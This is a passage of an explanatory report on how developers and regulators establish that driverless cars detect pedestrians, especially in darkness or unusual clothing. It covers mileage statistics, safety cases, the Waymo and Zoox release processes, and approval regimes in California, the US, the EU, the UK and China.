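A fleet as deadly to pedestrians as the average human driver would have a 58% chance of driving 271.3 million miles without killing one. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths, and does not report them separately. It does report crashes that killed or seriously injured anyone, including its own passengers, and had 95% fewer of those than its human benchmark. Fewer serious injuries make fewer deaths likely, but do not establish the death rate.

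Waymo added about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace it would need about six more years to reach 1.5 billion. The national death rate is only a rough standard for city streets. If the local human rate were 0.5 per 100 million miles, 600 million miles would be enough.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made this argument in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for RAND, a US research organisation. Deaths among all road users then ran at 1.09 per 100 million miles, and they calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before putting cars on sale. Waymo's mileage has since come close to their figure, but only because the cars were already in service.

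A new company has driven far fewer miles. California's permit thresholds are on the scale of 50,000 miles, about four years of driving for one person. Driving that far without striking a pedestrian shows only that a car strikes fewer than about one every 17,000 miles. Human drivers in Waymo's cities injure a pedestrian about once every 2.9 million miles, so a car 170 times as dangerous could still drive 50,000 miles without striking one.

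### How an average hides a group

After the IIHS study, Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices, argued that people should judge this technology by data from millions of miles, not by "a single viral video" (Smart Cities Dive). That is sound advice for judging the overall crash rate, but not for finding a rare kind of detection failure, which barely changes the average.

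Suppose 1% of a car's encounters are with people it detects poorly, perhaps because of reflective strips, and each of those encounters carries twenty times the usual risk. If the usual risk is 1, the average is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 20 = 1.19

Total risk rises by only 19%. Suppose that in ordinary encounters the car has 7% of a human driver's risk of hitting a pedestrian. Assuming that people drive equally well around both groups, the car's risk of hitting someone in reflective strips is 140% of a human driver's, so those pedestrians would be safer around a human driver. The fleet as a whole would still have 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than human drivers, compared with 93% fewer without the added risk.

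The crashes might not reveal the problem either. The group would account for about 17% of them, but there is a 28% chance that a sample of seven would include no one from the group. Even if two of the seven involved people from the group, nobody could calculate the group's crash rate without knowing how many such people the cars had passed safely. A developer can count them by searching its recordings. No comparable count exists for human drivers, so the developer has to compare the group's risk with that of other pedestrians.

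A crash rate also depends on pedestrians' behavior as well as on detection. Some people jump out of the way of a car that has not detected them, and others walk into the side of one that has stopped. A fleet that often fails to detect pedestrians can therefore have few crashes, at least until it encounters people who cannot move quickly.

### New software and new cities

Miles driven by older software are evidence about that software. Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many releases, and Waymo drove more than a third of them in the first half of 2026. Waymo argues that splitting the miles by release would leave too few for statistics, and that researchers commonly pool several versions of a safety feature. Both points are fair, but pooled miles measure the fleet's record so far and don't show whether a release installed last week is safe.

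Pedestrian injury crashes are too rare to show quickly whether a software update has made the cars more dangerous. At its recent pace, Waymo drives about 15.5 million miles in four weeks. At its average crash rate, it would expect 0.4 pedestrian injury crashes in that time. If a faulty update tripled the rate, the expected number would rise to 1.2, and there would still be a 30% chance of none. The school-bus fault of August 2025 shows that an update can introduce a dangerous error into a fleet with a good record.

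Miles driven on earlier software still show that a developer's approval process has produced safe releases before. That is a reason to expect the next release to be safe, provided that the developer has not loosened its checks or changed too much at once. New sensors weaken this inference more than a small change to route planning does. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, which Waymo published in 2020, described its results as "a snapshot in time".

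Miles driven in one city may not show how safe the cars will be for pedestrians in another, where streets, weather, clothing and crossing habits may differ. None of the cities in Waymo's comparison gets much snow, so the data contain almost no evidence about pedestrians in heavy winter coats against snow. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo has not yet operated.

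Insurers have long given partial credit to old experience. A developer could similarly count, for example, ten miles in Phoenix as one mile in a new city. This weight is a judgement, so the developer should justify it with tests on recordings from the new city. The developer should also give almost no credit for conditions the cars have never met.

A fleet can produce evidence about pedestrian injuries in a single city fairly soon. Judged against the average human rate for Waymo's cities, about 8.7 million miles without injuring a pedestrian would show that the cars do no worse than human drivers. Waymo's cars in Atlanta had almost reached that distance by June, with 8.6 million miles. Showing the same for pedestrian deaths would take 1.5 billion miles.

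### How far near misses can replace crashes

A near miss is an encounter in which a car and a pedestrian almost collide. Engineers might define it as the two passing the same point within a second of each other, or as the car having to brake harder than a set limit. Near misses are far more common than crashes, so engineers can detect a change sooner by counting them. If Waymo's cars had 500 near misses for every pedestrian injury crash, they would have about 200 in four weeks, and engineers would notice within days if the rate tripled.

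Near misses can be used to estimate crashes only if the ratio of 500 to 1 holds. New software may change that ratio by braking earlier and more gently, which removes harmless near misses without preventing any crashes. Engineers should check the ratio against real crashes, but crashes are rare, which is why they use near misses in the first place. Methods for pedestrians are still being developed. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, tries to measure how dangerous an encounter is in any kind of traffic situation.

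When a human operator takes over from a self-driving car, simulation can estimate whether the car would have crashed otherwise. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, nearly all with a trained operator at the wheel, and counts both actual collisions and those predicted by simulation. The predictions depend on how the simulated pedestrian behaves, since a real pedestrian might have kept walking where the simulated one steps back.

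Other researchers estimate crash rates without fleet mileage. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track. The system crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. An outside tester can therefore expose a very unsafe system before it reaches the public. Confirming that a good system crashes less than once in millions of miles is much harder, because small errors in the simulator could be larger than the crash rate being measured.

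If the car's own software counts near misses, it leaves out those involving pedestrians it never detected. An update that makes the detector worse could reduce recorded near misses, because the car would brake for fewer people. Developers should therefore count near misses by running a separate detector on the raw recordings after the drive.

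## Building and challenging the safety case

Track tests, simulations, recordings and fleet mileage all give incomplete evidence about missed pedestrians. A safety case is a written argument that combines this evidence to explain why a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in particular conditions. Developers use it to decide whether to release software. If they share it with outsiders, those readers can look for the weakest step in the argument.

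### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car detects pedestrians in time at night". Evidence is a result that bears on the claim, such as a record of 300 track runs. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim. Assumptions are what the developer takes for granted, for example that a test dummy reflects light as a person does. If all 300 runs used a dummy in ordinary clothes, the claim could still be false for someone in a rain cape, even if the record is accurate.

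Developers break a large claim into smaller ones that they can test. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* presents the safety case for a driver-assistance system. Its top claim is that the pedestrian-recognition software meets its safety requirements within its operational design domain. Half of the argument covers how the developers built the software, and half covers how it works once installed. The case follows AMLAS, a published method for machine-learning systems. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for concentrating on development and not fully explaining how the argument for one component fits into the case for the whole car.

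Formal logic can expose gaps in a persuasive argument. In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) wrote a case for software that compensates for badly placed boxes around pedestrians, then translated it into formal logic so that a theorem-proving program could check it. They report that the check exposed missing claims. Such a proof shows that the conclusion follows from the claims, but engineers still need to test whether the claims are true.

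### What the standards ask for

UL 4600, a US standard now in its third edition, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case and gives developers long lists of topics to consider, called prompt elements. According to the scope text reproduced by GlobalSpec, a car doesn't have to provide full service in every listed situation, but its developer must argue that the risk is acceptable. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient". The standard sets no acceptable level of risk, so two developers could conform while tolerating very different rates of missed pedestrians.

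ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when the camera works perfectly but the network fails to recognise someone in a cape. Faults, such as a loose camera cable, fall under an older standard, ISO 26262. Developers following ISO 21448 are expected to reduce the risk from hazardous situations they know about and to search for ones they don't.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) summarises its process, in which developers start with a safety argument and a set of requirements, then manage the data and build the model. They should draw the requirements partly from weaknesses they find once the system is in use.

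*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already converted an acceptable risk for the whole car into an error rate for its AI. In the earlier example, this was the step from "one collision per 100 million miles" to "one missed pedestrian in 100,000". A developer could follow the AI guidance carefully and still aim for the wrong error rate.

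### One branch in full

Suppose a developer claims that its cars detect pedestrians at night in time, even when they wear reflective or unusual clothing. Under the sample requirement above, "in time" means that the car has a stable track of the pedestrian by the time it is 65 metres away, with no more than one failure in 10,000 for each combination of light, posture and clothing. The developer needs at least seven sub-claims to support this claim.

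| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | Assumptions | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 metres is enough to stop | Measured reaction times and braking distances, including slow results | Speed is at most 72 km/h and friction at least 0.4 | A stop that takes more than 65 metres |
| The clothing list covers what people wear at night | Recordings that people have searched without relying on the detector | The recordings include roadworks, rain and festivals | New recordings keep revealing unlisted outfits |
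| The sensors record enough of the person | Camera contrast and lidar returns for each outfit at 65 metres | Lenses are clean and headlights work | An outfit that leaves the camera only bright bars and the lidar too few points |
| The software forms a stable track and keeps it | Held-out recordings, with simulation and track runs as checks | Encounters are independent and the labels include everyone | Too many misses, or misses that cluster on one outfit |
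| The car responds correctly to the track | Track tests of the whole car | Dummies move and reflect light as people do | The car tracks a dummy and still hits it |
| The car slows when it cannot see well enough | Tests with glare, smoke and dirty lenses | The visibility check still works when a sensor is blinded | The car keeps its speed in smoke |
| New software preserves all of this | A full regression run before each release | The tests cover whatever the update changed | A release that misses more people in any clothing group |

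The sub-claim about tracking needs the most data, about 30,000 encounters without a miss. Suppose a fleet meets someone in reflective strips on an unlit street once every 500 miles. A fleet with Waymo's recent mileage would have 30,000 such encounters in about four weeks, although many would involve the same workers at the same sites. A new company with 50,000 miles would have only 100 encounters and, even with no misses, could show only that the miss rate is below 3%.

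A developer that relies on a second sensor to reach the target also needs evidence of how often both sensors miss the same person, because their misses may not be independent.

The clothing list can never be complete, but engineers can estimate how much it leaves out. In a random sample, the share of pedestrians whose outfit appears exactly once is roughly the chance that the next pedestrian will wear something new (the Good-Turing estimate). If 40 of 20,000 pedestrians wear outfits that appear only once, about one pedestrian in 500 will wear something that isn't on the list. If the car misses one in 20 of those people, unlisted outfits alone cause one miss per 10,000 pedestrians at night, ten times the average rate the sample requirement allows.

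Even good evidence for every sub-claim may leave the main claim in doubt. If each of the seven sub-claims independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all seven are true is only about 70%.

After release, a single miss doesn't necessarily disprove a claim that allows for some misses. Koopman and Wagner recommend checking the fleet's whole record to see whether an incident is within the permitted rate or part of a trend. If the true miss rate is the claimed one in 10,000 encounters, there is a 39% chance of at least one miss in 5,000 encounters, but only a 1.4% chance of three or more. Three misses would be strong evidence against the claim. The developer could then fix the fault or narrow the claim, for example by limiting speed where the car is likely to meet road workers.

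### An assessor's questions

An assessor should ask how the developer produced the evidence before asking how good the results are.

1. Was the requirement set before the test? The assessor should ask for dated records of the pass mark, the number of trials and the software version. A developer that chose 45 metres after seeing its cars fail at 65 has described its cars rather than tested them.
2. Who chose the cases? If the engineers who built the fix also chose the outfits, they may have picked ones they expected the car to handle. Someone else should choose them, and the assessor should add some without warning.
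3. What was excluded? Suppose a developer reports 300 runs without a miss, which puts the miss rate below 1%, but discarded 12 other runs as invalid. If the car missed the dummy in three of those, counting all 312 runs raises the upper bound to 2.5%. The assessor should watch the discarded runs and ask who rejected them, and whether that person already knew the results.
4. What did the developer predict and get wrong? Engineers who wrote down honest predictions will have some failures to show. If they predicted that reflective jackets would cause misses and found that separate strips did, the case should say so and explain what they changed. A perfect record suggests easy predictions, or predictions written afterwards.
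5. Which result would have stopped release? The answer should be a number and the name of someone with the authority to say no. The assessor should also ask when that person last did so. If no result could have stopped the release, the tests had no bearing on the decision.

### How Waymo and Zoox decide on a release

Waymo published its approval process in May 2025. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) lists twelve criteria for each release. Six are the most relevant to failures to detect pedestrians.

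| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| Collision avoidance testing | Whether the car does as well as a model of an attentive driver when someone else creates a conflict |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, from real and simulated events, compared with human drivers |
| Vulnerable road users | How the car behaves close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
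| High severity | Situations that could cause serious injury, and how often engineers discover new ones |
| Risk management | Whether staff have dealt with every known risk above "very low" |
| Field safety | New hazards that appear once the cars are in service |

The others are system safety, cybersecurity, verification and validation, impeded progress (such as blocking traffic), compliance with road rules, and the worst plausible harm from software bugs.

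The specialist in charge of each method recommends targets and reports on how the new software performed. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and makes a recommendation. A Safety Board approves the targets before the evaluation and approves the release afterward. The board can also limit where and how far the cars drive.

This answers the assessor's first question well, at least on paper, but the answer to the last is less clear. No criterion automatically blocks a release, because Waymo weighs all twelve together. Favarò and colleagues write that single events have blocked deployments, but they give no examples and publish no targets. None of the criteria specifically covers clothing, so an outsider can't tell what miss rate for road workers would make the board refuse a release.

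The process also has at least one known failure. Compliance with road rules is one of its twelve criteria, but three months after publishing the process, Waymo released the software that made some cars drive past stopped school buses.

In August 2026, as it began charging passengers in Las Vegas, Zoox published its method for estimating how many miles its cars will drive per collision, injury and death. The method combines the risks from the driving software, the vehicle and the staff who support it (Zoox, 2026). Before Zoox makes any safety-relevant change, the estimate must meet targets "significantly safer" than human driving.

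To make the estimate, Zoox searches simulations for likely collisions and weights the results by how often its cars meet each situation. On a closed course, it stages events that are hard to simulate, including some that test perception. It then tests the software on public roads in vehicles with human drivers. In the robotaxi, a separate collision checker with its own perception software can overrule the planned path. This could protect a pedestrian the main system misses, unless the checker misses them too.

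Waymo and Zoox disagree about whether such different risks can be combined into one number. Favarò and colleagues write that nobody can currently do this. Qi Hommes, a Zoox vice president, told Axios that Zoox does, and that 3 million miles of driving have given it "quite a high confidence" in its predictions. That is enough driving to test a prediction about minor collisions. But human drivers in Waymo's cities injure a pedestrian only about once every 2.9 million miles and kill one far less often, so 3 million miles provide little evidence about whether predictions of pedestrian injuries and deaths are accurate.

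A total can also hide a weakness that affects few people. Zoox accepts that rare situations barely change its estimate, so it keeps a separate set of simulated emergencies in which the car must do at least as well as a typical human driver. This safeguard is sensible, but it covers only situations Zoox thought to include. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) points out that Zoox doesn't define "significantly safer" or publish its fleet's current figure.

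On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, then braked hard and tried to steer away. Zoox recalled all 105 of its robotaxis on 8 July because their software might not detect such smoke, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). A car that doesn't recognise smoke may not slow down for firefighters hidden in it. Zoox found no injuries and no similar event. The affected software had been on public roads since 23 April, so Zoox's pre-release checks did not prevent the failure.

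### The dispute over safety cases

Defenders of safety cases argue that nothing else can combine so many kinds of evidence. A track test can't show what pedestrians wear on public roads, a recording can't show whether new software would have stopped in time, and a mileage total can't show which pedestrians the car misses. UL Standards & Engagement, which publishes UL 4600, gives the example of a pedestrian who enters the road unexpectedly. A safety case should explain how each part of the system responds to that pedestrian, what timing the developer assumed, what evidence supports the explanation and what risk remains.

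Critics reply that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to conclude that it is. The standard example is the British Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had reached a hot pipe, as Haddon-Cave (2017) recounts in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. The aircraft's safety case had "missed the key dangers", in Haddon-Cave's words (quoted in Hawkins, 2025, *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*).

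Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, blames confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. In a mailing-list post, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, she argues that reviewers share this bias and that regulators would need more expertise than is practical to judge each argument. She prefers detailed rules based on past experience. But there is less experience with driverless cars, and manufacturers can tune a system to a fixed test, as they may have done with the standard pedestrian dummy.

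Habli, Alexander and Hawkins support safety cases, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible objection and that researchers have done little to test whether safety cases make systems safer. Leveson wrote in *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that some industries that adopted safety cases have had much higher accident rates, but Peter Wilkinson questions that claim in a review of the paper. Leveson's example is offshore drilling, which is also dangerous for reasons unrelated to safety cases.

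One critic, Philip Koopman, helped write UL 4600. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he argues that rare situations are individually unlikely but so numerous that their combined risk is large. Some are unfamiliar combinations of ordinary things, such as a student wearing a T-shirt with a stop sign printed on it. A safety case covers a stated operating environment, but nobody can list everything that will appear on a city street. Koopman also warns that retraining may not fix a failure that engineers have found.

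Secrecy makes a safety case harder to check. UL 4600 doesn't require a developer to show its safety case to the public or any outside body, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. An assessment report can state how far the developer conformed to the standard without including the safety argument itself. Developers have a legitimate interest in protecting their software, but they could publish the number of encounters, misses and excluded cases for each clothing group without revealing how the software works.

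### Independent assessment and other remedies

Koopman's main remedy for bias is an independent assessor. *Independence and Safety* describes an imagined assessor who works for the head of engineering. The head of engineering will earn a large bonus if the release is on time, and will fire an assessor who refuses to approve it. Even an honest assessor might approve it anyway. Koopman therefore counts a review as independent only if the reviewers are technically competent and have no substantial incentive to reach a particular answer. A reviewer whose stock options depend on the launch would fail this test, as would a consultant who had helped prepare the case.

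UL 4600 requires assessors to disclose conflicts of interest and bars anyone who worked on the design from assessing it. For life-critical systems, an outside organisation must also confirm the assessors' independence, but the developer may still employ them. Koopman adds that companies should be clear about what happens if the assessor says no. He thinks a required approval would give managers a reason to fix problems instead of pressing for a launch date.

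Waymo has adopted part of this approach. The safety specialists who write its safety case don't run its test methods, and another internal reviewer checks the case for bias. The Safety Board, however, makes the final decision. Waymo (2025) announced in November that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme. The auditors read policies, interviewed staff and found that the programme met an international standard and industry guidance. The audit is evidence that Waymo follows an orderly process, but it did not test whether the company's cars detect pedestrians.

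An outside assessor with access to the recordings could test that directly by choosing a few hundred encounters at random and checking them for people the software missed. The assessor could also have a separate team write the case that the car is unsafe for people in reflective clothing, and require the developer to answer it. Both would cost more than an audit of documents, but they would make the developer and its reviewers less likely to overlook the same fault.

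In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman proposes that a fleet should not substantially increase the risk to any identifiable group of road users, even if it reduces deaths overall. Under that rule, a developer could not justify often failing to detect construction workers by pointing to fewer crashes between cars.

The Center for Auto Safety's *Computer-Driven Vehicle (CDV) Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) suggests that regulators reduce secrecy by asking whether a developer has passed an independent audit, disclosed the significant risks it has not reduced, and saved enough data to establish the cause of a crash. For the clothing claim, those disclosures should include the outfits the developer has not tested.

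## What regulators require before a driverless fleet may operate

Where a developer's cars drive determines whether it must show anyone its safety case. California, the European Union, the UK and China all require some form of permission before driverless cars carry the public. The US federal government lets a company declare that its cars meet the rules, and checks afterwards. Some of these regimes test whether a car responds to a pedestrian, but none appears to run the test with pedestrians in reflective or unusual clothing.

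### California's permits

Under rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted on 28 April 2026, a company needs three permits in turn. The first allows testing with a safety driver, the second allows testing without one, and the third allows deployment, meaning use outside a test programme. For ordinary cars, each testing stage must cover at least 50,000 miles, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company therefore needs at least 100,000 test miles before its cars can carry paying passengers without a driver.

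The law firm Sidley notes in *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* that no other state requires a set number of test miles, and that statistical research casts doubt on the approach. As the earlier calculations showed, 50,000 miles can reveal a very dangerous car but can't establish a low rate of pedestrian injuries. A company must spread the miles throughout its operational design domain, so one that wants to operate at night should do some of its testing at night. The rules don't specify how much night testing is required or how many pedestrians the cars must encounter.

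The company must also submit a "comprehensive description" of its safety case. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* lists 14 topics for it to cover, including how the company tests its software, deals with failed tests and investigates incidents. The DMV may consult outside experts when it reviews the description.

A description leaves out much of the evidence. The California DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the full evidence may be "highly technical and voluminous". It also declined to prescribe one safety standard, because several recognised approaches exist. A reviewer who sees only a description could read that a car passed 300 night-time trials without learning that the dummy wore ordinary clothes in all of them. The DMV can ask for more information, but the reviewer would have to think to ask about the clothing.

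California's DMV approves deployment only if it is satisfied that the company has tested its system enough to show that it poses no "unreasonable risk" of death or injury. The rules don't define that phrase, as the law firm Covington points out, and they set no maximum miss rate. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* contains no test for pedestrians, clothing or darkness.

The deployment rules come closest to these conditions when they deal with weather. A company must list the conditions its cars can't handle reliably, explain how a car recognises bad weather that affects its driving, and describe what it then does. These requirements are relevant to a fleet that can't drive in fog, but the company only has to describe its method, because the rules don't set a test that the method must pass.

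### What happens after California grants a permit

Seven kinds of change need new approval, including a different type of road, a new area, new operating hours, and a top speed more than 15 mph higher. Each application for approval requires at least 25,000 test miles for an ordinary car. At the earlier example's rate of one person in reflective strips every 500 miles, those test miles would include about 50 such encounters, too few to show a miss rate below 5.8%.

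New software is not among the seven changes on the list, so a company can release a retrained pedestrian detector without returning to the DMV, as long as the update makes none of those changes. The same would be true of an update like the one that led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses.

The DMV regularly collects data on mileage, crashes, stranded cars and certain system failures. Companies applying to deploy must also report hard-braking events from the previous year. Like near-miss counts, these figures can leave out pedestrians the cars never detected but passed without hitting.

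Each car must store sensor data from at least the last 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep the data for three years. The DMV can demand video showing what the software was tracking, along with the car's steering and braking commands. Investigators could often use these records to tell whether the car failed to detect a pedestrian or detected the pedestrian but did not respond. The DMV can also ask the company what caused an incident and what it has done to prevent another.

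If the DMV finds a problem, it can reduce the number of cars, limit their roads, hours or weather, or require a person on board. It can impose these restrictions immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard". It can also suspend or revoke the permit, and it may suspend cars under an open federal recall of their driving software. In November 2026, it used its power to restrict permits to bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. To have a restriction lifted, a company must submit data on how it has addressed the problem, but under the rules the DMV decides how much data is enough.

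A robotaxi company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. The commission requires regular reports on the service and a plan for protecting passengers. It relies on the DMV's permit for driving safety, so its own permit doesn't show that it has tested how well the cars detect pedestrians. Covington says the DMV's new rules don't change the commission's requirements.

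### US federal rules: the company certifies its own cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal safety standards for vehicles, and each manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles comply. No federal agency approves a model before it goes on sale. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, but do not specify how well an automated driving system must drive. A company can therefore comply with every standard without showing NHTSA any results on pedestrian detection.

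NHTSA has long invited developers to publish safety self-assessments. Covington notes that the assessments are voluntary, that NHTSA neither approves nor comments on them, and that companies tend to submit general descriptions of their products.

Federal oversight of the driving itself mostly begins after something goes wrong. Under NHTSA's standing order, a company must report a crash in which its automated driving system hits a pedestrian, normally within five days. The agency can then investigate. If a company decides its cars have a safety defect, it must notify NHTSA within five working days and fix them free of charge. NHTSA can also order a recall, which the company can contest in court.

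A recall report must describe the defect and the remedy. It doesn't have to include test results showing that the remedy works, and NHTSA doesn't approve the new software before the company installs it. The agency can check the remedy later, as it began to do with its query into Waymo's school-bus fix.

Members of the public can also ask for an investigation. On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received a petition, with links to three videos, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed speed limits in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) shows that the agency opened a review on 9 October to decide whether to grant the petition. Speeding is fairly easy to film, but a bystander who films a robotaxi passing close to a pedestrian usually can't tell whether the car detected them.

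### The examination of Tesla's Cybercab

Tesla itself certified that its Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, met every applicable federal standard. The company began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an examination of the certification the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 cars, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). One main question is how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards did not apply to the car.

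On 10 September, NHTSA ordered Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath. Tesla could face penalties of up to $139 million if it doesn't answer fully and truthfully (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*). One request concerns a standard that requires the driver to operate the service brakes with a foot control. Lambert expects Tesla to argue that rules written for human drivers don't apply to a car that does all the driving.

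Tesla asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. The public version of Tesla's response contains one sentence, quoted in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026): "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." NHTSA can read and judge the full response, but outsiders can't check Tesla's reasoning. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a conclusion since.

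Zoox, whose robotaxis also lack a steering wheel and pedals, instead asked NHTSA for permission and received it in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). NHTSA is also rewriting its standards and has started work on eight new rules, including ones on brake pedals and mirrors, but the existing standards apply until it finishes (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification*).

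The result could affect where the Cybercab may operate, because California accepts a car without manual controls only if it meets all applicable federal standards or has an approved exemption. But the examination concerns Tesla's certification of the car's equipment, so neither outcome would show whether the car detects people in the dark.

### Federal bills and the emergency-braking rule

The latest version of the SELF DRIVE Act, a proposed national law on driverless cars, would require developers to have a safety case and would override some state laws. A House panel advanced it by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026 (Briceno, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*, 2026). Earlier versions failed in 2017 and 2021 (Sidley, *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

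Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected that the draft bill would not require companies to submit their safety cases routinely to NHTSA, Smart Cities Dive reported. The bill would also bar states from restricting the introduction of automated driving systems whose manufacturers have developed a safety case. Depending on how courts read it, the bill could therefore weaken California's review without creating a federal one. It would replace NHTSA's crash-reporting order with a national data repository open to state and local transport agencies.

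By June, the House Energy and Commerce Committee had passed a separate vehicle-safety bill that lacked major provisions on driverless cars (Holland & Knight, 2026). Another House committee had approved the BUILD America 250 Act, but its sections on automated driving focus on commercial vehicles such as heavy trucks (Sidley, *The BUILD America 250 Act*). Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) called the path to a comprehensive federal law "uncertain", and Congress does not appear to have passed one since.

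The federal rule that deals most directly with detecting pedestrians concerns automatic emergency braking, a driver-assistance function. NHTSA adopted it in 2024, and most manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply, according to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The rule covers all new light vehicles and includes tests with pedestrian dummies in daylight and darkness. In one test, the dummy starts out hidden from the approaching car. NHTSA corrected an error in that test in November 2024.

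The rule would set a useful minimum, but it covers only a few staged emergencies and does not test a range of clothing.

### Approval before use in Europe, Britain and China

Many countries outside the US use type approval, in which a public authority examines a model before the manufacturer can sell it. Countries that apply United Nations rules can recognise each other's approvals. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves on motorways, where pedestrians should rarely be, while a person stays ready to take over. It requires the car to avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses its path at up to 5 km/h, an ordinary walking pace, if nothing obstructs the car's view of them.

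In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation for all kinds of automated driving systems. It would require a safety case, an audit of the company's safety management, physical tests and reports on cars in use. The UN's main vehicle-regulation forum was due to vote on the draft in June, and it could take effect in early 2027.

The European Union has had rules for fully driverless vehicles since 2022, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. The manufacturer must give an approval authority its safety analysis and test results. The authority audits the company and has the vehicle tested in scenarios that include pedestrians. The rules originally limited approval to small series, which for cars meant 1,500 of each type a year. Each member state can still decide where a driverless service may run.

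The EU rules suggest, but do not require, a target of no more than one death per 10 million hours of driving. For a car averaging 20 mph, that is one death per 200 million miles. A developer would need about 600 million miles without a death to show from driving alone that its cars meet the target. The target covers deaths of all kinds, so a car could meet it while often failing to detect people in one type of clothing.

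European rules are stricter than California's about software updates. Under UN Regulation 156, the manufacturer must assess whether an update affects anything the authority approved and, if so, seek approval for the change. A retrained pedestrian detector therefore receives outside scrutiny only if the manufacturer recognises that the retraining affects what the authority approved.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a car only if it can drive itself "safely and legally". The government must write safety principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver. The Act makes it a crime to give false safety information or withhold important facts, and provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to find causes rather than assign blame. It does not itself set tests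 for how well a car detects pedestrians, or how clothing or darkness affects detection.

The British government plans to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. It planned to open a separate permit scheme for passenger services in spring 2026, so that companies could run pilots before the full system is working. Taxi-like services also need the consent of the local licensing authority.

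China combines national rules with permits from individual cities. National rules from 2021 require a car to pass tests on a closed track before it drives on public roads, and these tests include responding to pedestrians who cross or walk along the road. Before carrying passengers in a demonstration service, the company must complete at least 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres (about 620 miles) of road testing in the area. California requires far more, 50,000 miles, but unlike China it does not list pedestrian detection as something to test.

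Under a national pilot begun in 2023, China's industry ministry approves particular vehicle models with automated driving systems for use on a limited set of roads. It has since drafted a mandatory national safety standard for these systems, which was not due to take effect before 2027.

| Regime | What the company must show before use | Who decides | Pedestrians, clothing and darkness |
|---|---|---|---|
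| California | Test miles, a described safety case and signed certifications | The DMV, and the utilities commission for passenger service | No specific test of any of them |
| US federal | That the vehicle's equipment meets federal standards | The manufacturer, with later checks by NHTSA | None for automated driving; the 2029 braking rule covers pedestrians by day and night |
| UN Regulation 157 | Safety documents and test results | A national approval authority | A crossing pedestrian, but no range of clothing |
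| European Union | Safety analysis, an audit and test results | An approval authority, then the member state for the service | Pedestrian scenarios, but no range of clothing |
| UK | That the car can drive itself safely and legally | The transport secretary | None named in the Act |
| China | Track tests, then road tests | National ministries and cities | Pedestrian track tests, but no range of clothing |

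Where the table names no test for darkness, a regulator can still ask about it if the company's operational design domain includes night driving.

### What a company must show after a missed pedestrian

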